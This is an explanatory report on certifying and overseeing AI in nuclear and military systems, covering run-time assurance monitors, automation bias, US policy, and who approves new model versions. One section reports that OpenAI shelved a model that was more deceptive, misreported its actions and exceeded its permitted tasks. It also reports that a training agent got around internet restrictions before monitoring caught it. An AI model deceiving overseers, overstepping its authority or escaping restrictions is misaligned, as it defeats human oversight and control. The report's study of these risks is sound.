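If the model shares a processor with the critical software, the US Air Force wants an operating system that follows ARINC 653, an aviation standard for separating programs in both memory and time. Separation in time matters because a model that used the processor for too long could delay a Safing Command without touching the critical software's memory. A large model would probably need its own chips, which would make the partition easier to check.

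Whether a model can stay outside depends on its job:

| Use of the model | Can it stay outside? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs | Yes | The model only receives data |
| Suggesting targets or routes to a mission planner | Yes | A person enters the data into the weapon system |
| Blocking a release when a photograph does not match the target | Possibly | The model cannot cause a release, only prevent one |
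| Routing encrypted Critical Signals | Probably not | Software built for the weapon system that passes on these signals needs technical evaluation |
| Summarizing the weapon's status for the crew | Probably not | The crew's weapon displays have their own strict rules |
| Confirming the target on its own | No | The model would be validating a Critical Signal |

### A model that can only block

The US Air Force normally requires technical evaluation of components that provide navigation information. It exempts them when the information can only stop a Critical Signal, particularly launch or release, and plays no part in Navigation Validation. The exemption exists because wrongly keeping a weapon on the aircraft reduces reliability but does not make the weapon more dangerous.

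The recognizer from the earlier sections is inside the part that needs certifying, because the weapon system relies on it to confirm the target. A designer could change that by having certified navigation software validate the location without the recognizer. The recognizer could then do nothing except block the release when the photograph did not match. Suppose the certified software accepts the wrong place in one mission in 1,000, and the recognizer misses a tenth of those errors. Together they would accept the wrong place in one mission in 10,000. If the recognizer caught none of the errors, the rate would return to one in 1,000, so the Safety Center would not need to trust it.

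The drawback is that some authorized missions would fail. A recognizer that rejected 5 percent of correct scenes would stop one authorized release in 20, and an enemy could raise that rate with smoke or paint. The Air Force would class this as a reliability problem, but commanders also need nuclear weapons to work when the president orders their use.

The design would also lose the benefit of continuous delivery. Because the critical software would accept an input from the model, each new version of the recognizer would probably need at least regression testing, even though the critical software could easily check a message that contained only "match" or "no match".

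A program office could instead pair the recognizer with an inertial system and present them as two independent navigation sources, which might exempt both from technical evaluation under the rule described earlier. This argument is weaker for a learned model than for a radar, because an enemy who knew roughly where the bomber expected to find its target could put a decoy nearby, and both sources might then agree on the wrong place.

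### Overriding a model that goes wrong

The small "keep alive" device described earlier also limits how much a team must prove about a complex program. It switches off critical functions when the main processor stops signaling. The US Air Force also requires a hardware timer on each nuclear critical processor to help detect software failures.

These devices would help if a model crashed or froze, but not if the recognizer accepted the wrong town, because its processor would keep sending the message on schedule. To catch that kind of failure, a device has to check what the complex component is doing, not just whether it is running.

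Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. It usually works like this:

1. The complex component, such as a neural network, controls the aircraft.
2. A monitor, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, uses trusted sensors to check whether the aircraft is still within safe limits.
3. If the aircraft is about to leave those limits, the monitor hands control to a simple backup that engineers have also verified.
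4. The complex component may regain control when the danger has passed.

Suppose a network flies a drone toward a boundary at 20 metres per second, and the backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 / 8 = 50 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone travels another 10 metres, so the monitor's trigger point must be at least 60 metres from the boundary, regardless of why the network was flying toward it.

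In 2017 the standards body ASTM International issued F3269, a standard practice for this approach. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the approach to learned components because of the problems with traceability and code coverage described earlier. The company aimed to allow unexpected behavior in the component while ensuring that it did not affect safety.

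*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer) describes a demonstration with a neural network that steers an aircraft as it taxis, in which monitors kept the system safe despite defects in the network. In the project's videos, Collins Aerospace showed the monitors intervening when the network had a simulated defect. This is encouraging, but the team knew what kind of failure to expect because it had simulated the defect.

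Researchers have also found faults that a monitor would need to catch. Cofer (2023) reports a mathematical analysis of a Boeing network for avoiding collisions. The network always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but the analysis found a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could catch this by measuring the distance between the aircraft, without any analysis of the network.

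NASA researchers have tested the approach in flight. Ancel et al. (2024) describe drones whose safety functions ran independently of an uncertified autopilot. The functions estimated risk during flight and could respond automatically or through a pilot.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which overrides the pilot, has the strongest record. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The US military flight-tested the system over mountains before fielding it in 2014, and has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. It works partly because the unsafe state is easy to define.

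### When nobody can define the unsafe state

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) shows how much work it takes to define safety constraints even in a favourable case. The paper concerns a monitor for neural networks that fly aircraft in formation. The monitor had to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Engineers can express both constraints as distances and positions, but the researchers still used a formal hazard analysis to work them out first.

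The recognizer is in an unsafe state when it accepts the wrong place. A monitor could catch some of these errors by rejecting any match more than, say, 500 metres from the inertial system's reported position. It could not tell the target from a similar building 200 metres away, because the designers rely on the recognizer for that judgment.

A language model that advises officers on whether a radar warning is real would be harder still to monitor. Its unsafe state is a persuasive wrong answer, and if a simple program could spot one, the model would be unnecessary. The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a crew can make a weapon safe before release, but an officer who must decide whether an attack is under way has no neutral option.

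Run-time assurance also works best alongside other evidence about the complex component. If a network constantly pushed the aircraft toward its limits, the backup would fly most of the time, and any rare flaw in the monitor would have many more chances to cause a failure.

### The person at the boundary

The US Air Force exempts aircraft mission planning software from certification because an operator enters the targeting data. A model that recommended a target location to that operator would therefore be exempt too, even if the operator entered every recommendation unchanged.

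The software that carries the data to the aircraft needs technical evaluation, only one crew member at a time may enter the data, and the weapon system must warn the operator of improper entries. None of these checks would detect valid coordinates for the wrong place. If a model confused two towns with similar names and the operator did not notice, the certified software would send the wrong coordinates to the weapon.

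Nuclear planning has other checks, many of them secret, so a model's mistake would not necessarily reach an aircraft. But the exemption depends on the operator's judgment. Psychologists have studied how well people judge automated advice, and they call relying on it too much automation bias.

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

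Experience does not remove the problem. In a study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which an automated message falsely warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who faced this event shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Shutting down an engine can be a sensible precaution, so the false memories are stronger evidence of bias than the shutdowns.

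People can also trust automation too little. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, but a short introductory course could lead people to rely on AI too much.

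If a mission-planning model suggested a wrong location once in every 1,000 plans, and planners accepted 65 percent of its wrong suggestions, as the students did, about one plan in 1,540 would contain a wrong location. The human check would make the system only about 1.5 times safer. Trained planners with enough time should do better than students in a laboratory, but the Air Force's exemption doesn't require anyone to test this.

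A verification team could test whether planners catch the model's errors by mixing wrong suggestions into planning exercises. If planners caught all of 300 independent planted errors, the team could say with 95 percent confidence that they missed fewer than 1 percent of errors of that kind. Planners who knew about the planted errors might be more alert, which would make the results look better than normal performance unless the Air Force also planted errors in routine work. Asking planners to choose a location before seeing the model's suggestion might also help them catch errors.

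### US policy on AI in nuclear command and control

The gap is wider in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns of attacks, helps the president make decisions and carries orders to the forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, the network has more than 200 components and already uses simpler forms of AI in areas such as early-warning sensors. Much of the network operates before anyone intends to use a weapon.

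Congress's defense policy act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The policy covers how weapon systems function, how forces validate communications from command authorities, and the principle that executing a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

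Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the provision ensures that humans keep control of final authorization. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the text and had reason to emphasize the provision's strength. Congress wrote "should", and in this section it named no office to check compliance and set no test for a system to pass. The section refers to carrying out the president's decision but not to the advice that comes before it.

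In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, also treats it as a starting point. The statement gave neither country a way to verify what the other was doing.

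The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would go further by prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had used similar wording in a 2024 framework for AI in national security. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on June 8, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

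The word "informing" would extend the rule to advice, but the bill prohibits only removing the human. An officer who passed on a model's assessment without questioning it would still be in the chain. Lawyers could argue that this removes the human in practice, since the bill also covers uses with that "outcome". For weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets, the U.S. Senate bill mentions optional tests of whether operators have enough time to use their judgment and can reject a recommendation.

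| Instrument | Status | What people must control | Does it cover a model that advises them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force software manual | Mandatory for Air Force programs | Critical Signals | No, if a person enters the data |
| U.S. Congress, section 1638 | Law stating a policy | Execution of the president's decisions | Not explicitly |
| US-China statement | Political commitment | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
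| U.S. Senate bill | Proposed | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Only if AI removes the human |

US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces, has welcomed AI with some caution. Its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a 2024 conference that the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernize the network, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He also called for research into the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI could introduce. The Institute for Security and Technology discussed its work on AI in the network at the command's 2026 symposium, according to *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026).

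USSTRATCOM has ways to measure the existing network, but they don't transfer easily to AI. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a June 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The command asks the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon. For one radio link to missile launch facilities, it rates 99 percent connectivity as satisfactory and below 96 percent as unacceptable. Hayes found no measure of the reliability of AI algorithms and says any updated methods remain opaque.

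The command's measures also concern whether the forces can carry out an order, so they would not show whether a model had misled the people who gave that order.

### The case for adding AI, and the case against

Supporters mostly argue that AI would give leaders better information and more time. U.S. Congress sees opportunities for AI to help protect communications and early-warning networks, plan more efficiently in ways that reduce collateral damage, and model how weapons behave as they age. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

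RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, cites his estimate that an intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive and that newer weapons could leave as little as three minutes to respond. Because there is so little time, some experts want an AI version of the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. They think the certainty of retaliation would deter an attack.

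Orlando opposes this, and his best evidence is two false alarms. In October 1960, a new warning system in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but its radar had detected the rising moon. The station corrected the report before anyone told the president. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and did not report it as an attack. Orlando believes that the Soviet leadership would almost certainly have launched if Petrov had reported the missiles, though nobody can know this.

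Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. If it judged 1,000 ambiguous events a year and got 0.1 percent wrong, it would raise about one false alarm a year, while no nuclear attack has occurred since 1945. Both systems were arguably crude, and a modern model might make fewer mistakes. People cause false alarms too. In 1979, test data fed into American warning computers appeared on officers' screens as a large Soviet attack. But a more accurate system would also give officers less practice at doubting it.

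AI could create nuclear risks before anyone considers launching. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns about "left of launch" operations, which try to predict and prevent an enemy launch. If a model wrongly predicted a launch, the United States might attack the missiles with conventional weapons or cyber operations. The rule requiring human control of nuclear weapons would not cover that attack. The Federation of American Scientists says that AI good enough to track another country's nuclear forces could lead that country to doubt it could retaliate and to build more weapons.

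The danger of using a model depends heavily on its job. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, though work continues on areas such as cybersecurity for the command network. A model that flags suspicious network traffic can be wrong many times a day, because an analyst can investigate each alert without the time pressure of an incoming missile. If a model assessed incoming attacks, people would have to decide within minutes whether to believe it, and there would be almost no real attacks to learn from.

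The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common risk assessment that would test models together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The Air Force's exemption rests on the assumption that the human part of the system is reliable. The assessment would be most useful before the military relied on a model, because an officer who had used one for years might find it hard to make decisions without it.

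## Who approves a new model version today, and would a nuclear-style veto fit?

The organization that built a model, or the one that wants to use it, usually decides whether a new version is ready. The Pentagon requires senior approval for a small group of autonomous weapons, but it has also ordered its offices to field new commercial models within weeks. AI developers judge their own models before selling them, and governments rely mainly on voluntary commitments and audits, or on powers they can use only after a release.

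### Retesting autonomous weapons

The main US military rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has chosen.

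Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. At the second review, the officials confirm that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

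Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, even if their software ranks targets for the operator. Neither do certain defensive weapons supervised by a person, such as those that protect a base against a wave of incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, or to anything that isn't a weapon system. A chatbot that helps a staff officer write an attack plan can therefore reach its users without any of these officials reviewing it.

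The directive's retesting rules cover more weapons than its approval rules do. After the first round of operational testing, any further change to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs enough testing to show that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states, such as a new search mode, and test each one. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, they may have to test the whole system again. This makes sense for software with a defined list of states, but fine-tuning can change what a learned model does without adding a state that testers could find.

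An updated autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. The Department of Defense does not define "substantially", and its working group on these weapons gives advice only when an office asks. A program manager facing a deadline could argue that a retrained recognizer is still the same algorithm and needs no new review. That argument would be harder to make under nuclear certification, because several other offices judge the program's impact statement.

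The directive also requires evidence that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Nuclear designers, by contrast, try to build critical components that rarely need to change. Both approaches make sense, since a drone faces enemies who change their tactics every few weeks and a prearm module does not.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole, and cites a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, seven years after the original directive. The statement is old, but a strict approval process is of little use if no weapons go through it. Part of the difficulty is deciding which weapons the review covers, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that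 the definitions need an update.

Senator Schiff's bill on human authority would turn much of this process into law. The Senate text requires a new review if changes to a weapon "materially differ" from what officials approved. It leaves out the directive's further condition that the change must fall outside the scope of the earlier approval, so it would probably require reviews of more updates. The Pentagon's test director would also have to keep a central record of failures and unintended behaviour.

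### Commercial models within 30 days

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. He ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" and also asked for rapid updates of models already in use at every level of the force. The Department of War (2026) intends to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models through a platform called GenAI.mil.

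The military's thirty-day period therefore begins when a vendor publishes a model. That is shorter than the notice period a nuclear program must give before it requests bids for a change.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not found in statute. Directive 3000.09 and the Air Force's nuclear software manual are not statutes. Hegseth almost certainly did not have nuclear surety in mind, but the unclassified text makes no exception for it. His reasoning was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

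Some offices can still refuse approval, because military software normally needs an authority to operate, in which an official accepts its cybersecurity risk. MeriTalk reports that programmers writing proprietary software may use only AI services with this kind of approval, and that vendors must let officials audit and monitor the use. These approvals mainly protect data and networks, so an official could grant one without learning whether the model gives good advice about targets.

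The AI office is in an awkward position because it must both assure AI systems and speed up their deployment, jobs that the nuclear regime keeps apart. Under Directive 3000.09 it issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists proposed that it help run risk assessments of AI in nuclear command systems because it already handles AI assurance. Since January, Hegseth has also made it responsible for measuring and increasing the speed of deployment.

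The department went further in a memo on defences against drones, announced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. An official who denies a request must give written reasons, and if an office does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. The memo also forbids repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is close to the nuclear idea of a certified configuration, and it saves work without weakening the check.

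The department also wants battlefield results to count as evidence. MeriTalk quotes an October 2026 letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser on Project Agincourt, an initiative for autonomous weapons, promising that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Combat exposes problems that no one would think to create in a laboratory, but discovering them this way endangers people nearby. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 uses may also go unnoticed until the department has bought thousands of the weapon.

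KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official from each of 10 AI projects, out of more than 300. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, which is worrying even though the sample is small and some projects were at an early stage.

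Both armed services committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill called for teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies. Courtney writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that program managers have to meet the 30-day rule and the final act's binding requirements at the same time.

### When the developer is also the judge

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own tests had found the model to be more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurate in disclosing what it had done. The model also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

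Some of these faults may be linked to the model's greater persistence. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh a more persistent model against one that stays within its authority. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company will train the same base model further for later versions.

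This was a real refusal, and it had a commercial cost, because Anthropic launched a competing model on the same day. But OpenAI employees set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or how narrowly earlier models passed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and found, according to Mint, that the model was more likely than two older ones to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. The institute could publish that finding but had no power to stop the release.

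In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests and training data that outside testers would not. But access alone does not let them stop a release, and evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. The Air Force addresses a similar problem by temporarily barring verifiers from joining the developer's team.

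OpenAI also made a proposal on safety cases in September 2026. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the idea to safety-critical industries. A safety case could suit a chatbot, for which nobody has written criteria as precise as those for a prearm signal. However, the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so a regulator who wanted something closer to cross-check analysis would need a separate team to challenge the argument with its own tests.

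Neither kind of review would help with harm that occurs before release. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was still in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Unfinished launch software cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to a weapon, so the Air Force can wait until fielding to apply strict controls. A model that acts through tools may need controls from the start of training. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal uses in which a model might get around the company's oversight.

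### What governments can block

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois also has a law on audits. An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its own procedures. That can reveal a skipped test, but not whether the tests the company ran were any good.

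The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The act also excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

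A court might also act as a gatekeeper. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, has asked for an injunction barring new deployments without external safety verification. A judge could much more easily decide whether verification had taken place than whether it was adequate.

| | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Can the checker block release? | Is the tested version the shipped version? | Do testers withhold their methods from the developer? |
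|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force nuclear certification | A separate verification team, then the Safety Center | The government | Yes, the Safety Center can | Yes, and units may install no other | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Military testers, plus three senior officials for some weapons | The Pentagon | The officials can, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Changes need retesting, but only substantial ones need new approval | No general rule |
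| Commercial models under the 2026 strategy | The vendor, then cybersecurity officials | The vendor, for its own tests | Cybersecurity officials can, on security grounds | Not necessarily, since vendors update often | No, the vendor designs its own tests |
| OpenAI's release decision | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders decide | Outsiders cannot confirm it | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Depends on the arrangement | Only if the company agrees | They could confirm it, with enough access | Difficult inside the developer's offices |
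| Audits | An outside auditor | Usually the company | Not by the audit alone | An audit mostly covers procedures | Rarely |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or its experts | The Commission | Not beforehand, but it can order a withdrawal | It can test the version on sale | Possible |

### Who has drawn the analogy?

The best-known nuclear analogy for AI concerns international inspection. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The comparison supports outside inspection, but the IAEA does not approve software versions as the Air Force does.

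Amodei prefers an aviation analogy. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, so he knows that their slowness is a problem.

According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can with aircraft. This would be a real veto. However, the FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do some of its checking, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and that the Air Force does not allow for cross-check analysis.

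The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing AI expertise into nuclear oversight instead, by giving the Pentagon's AI office and advanced research agency seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the US arsenal. That would help the council judge AI inside nuclear systems, but it would not extend nuclear rules to AI models outside those systems.

In their 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that counts against approving any model by itself. One of their examples is a model that writes a persuasive email, which could be used for marketing or fraud. The text may be identical in both cases, so a tester who saw only the model could not tell which use to prevent.

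### The case for a veto over some military models

The best reason for a veto is that the Pentagon now rewards speed. Hegseth wants monthly reports on deployment speed, and usage and impact figures to guide future funding. An official who delays a model to investigate a strange result will look worse on these measures, and nobody will see any accident the delay prevented. A veto would work better if held by an office like the Safety Center, which has no schedule to meet.

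A developer's own tests also don't cover the military's uses. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. A company that does this well may still know little about how its model ranks targets from poor radar data. Hegseth wants models free of usage restrictions that limit lawful military applications. If a vendor removed some safeguards to comply, soldiers would use a different version from the one the vendor had tested for the public.

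Finally, a veto would require someone to decide when a new version counts as a new system. Suppose officers have spent a year learning where a planning model goes wrong, and the vendor replaces it overnight. The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes the officers aren't used to catching. Under the 30-day rule, nobody outside the fielding chain has to ask whether the officers' experience still applies.

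### Would it take too long?

Some checking fits easily into 30 days. To support a claim that a model picks a forbidden target in at most one of every 1,000 cases, a team would need about 100 independent trials a day without a failure. A limit of one in a million would need 100,000 a day, which is possible only if a computer can score the answers.

Full recertification would take longer. If a vendor released a model every 60 days and each check took 90, the newest approved model would always be between 90 and 150 days old. Hegseth has said that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and a veto of this kind would break his 30-day rule every time. He has a good case for models that summarize documents, but when a model chooses targets, a five-month-old version whose faults are known may well be safer than a new one. The department could exempt targeting models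 and keep the 30-day rule for everything else.

### Are there enough qualified teams?

The Pentagon does not currently have enough testers for a nuclear-style veto. KJZZ reports that its responsible AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. That division advises and educates, so testers would have to come from elsewhere. The Pentagon's independent test office could supply them, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

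Suppose 30 of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects needed independent checks, each check took five people three months, and vendors released four new models a year. The work would occupy 150 people full time. If each project accepted only one new model a year, fewer than 40 people could do it. A veto would be feasible if the department limited it to a few uses and let those projects skip versions. It would be harmful if the department announced it without hiring anyone, because an overworked office tends either to approve everything or to delay everything.

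### What about security patches?

Slow approval can leave a known weakness open to attack, as the nuclear rules could. Most patches, however, change the servers and programs around a model, not its weights. If designers keep that software separate from the weights, as the Air Force's rules on continuous delivery require, an automated test could be enough to approve those patches.

A weakness in the model itself, such as a phrase that makes it ignore its instructions, is the difficult case because the repair usually involves fine-tuning, which can change behaviour elsewhere. A military approval office could allow the repaired version for two weeks, with a person confirming every action, and withdraw it if the full tests had not finished by then. The counter-drone memo already allows time-bound approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk. Without an expiry date, emergency exceptions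 would soon become the normal way to release a model.

### A product with no single critical function

A general-purpose model can't be certified for all uses, because a chatbot has no counterpart to the Critical Signals. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the same conclusion.

The objection is much weaker against approval of a particular use. The military could approve a model for logistics and bar the same model from recommending targets. The Air Force already allows units to use some software on conventional missions but not nuclear ones, and Directive 3000.09 ties its approvals to particular missions, environments and targets. Keeping a model within its approved use would be difficult in practice. Hegseth's Agent Network project covers AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and an agent that starts by drafting plans could gradually take on more.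 The approval would have to control which tools and data the model could reach, because a written restriction would not stop a user from asking it for something else.

### Rivals that do not wait

Hegseth calls military AI "a race", and he is right that an enemy who fields better systems sooner could win battles. This argument against a veto is strongest in cyber defence and in fighting drones, where tactics change in weeks and an old model may be useless. An approval office should treat delay as a risk in those areas.

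But speed helps only if the model works. A targeting model that an enemy can fool with paint, or that fires on friendly troops, gives the other side the advantage, and commanders who have seen one such failure may stop using the good systems too. Hegseth offered no evidence that delay is the greater risk in every use, and the risks plainly differ between a drone interceptor and a model that advises on a missile warning. OpenAI's decision is a small piece of evidence against that claim, because the company held back a model while its closest competitor was launching one and judged the loss worth taking.
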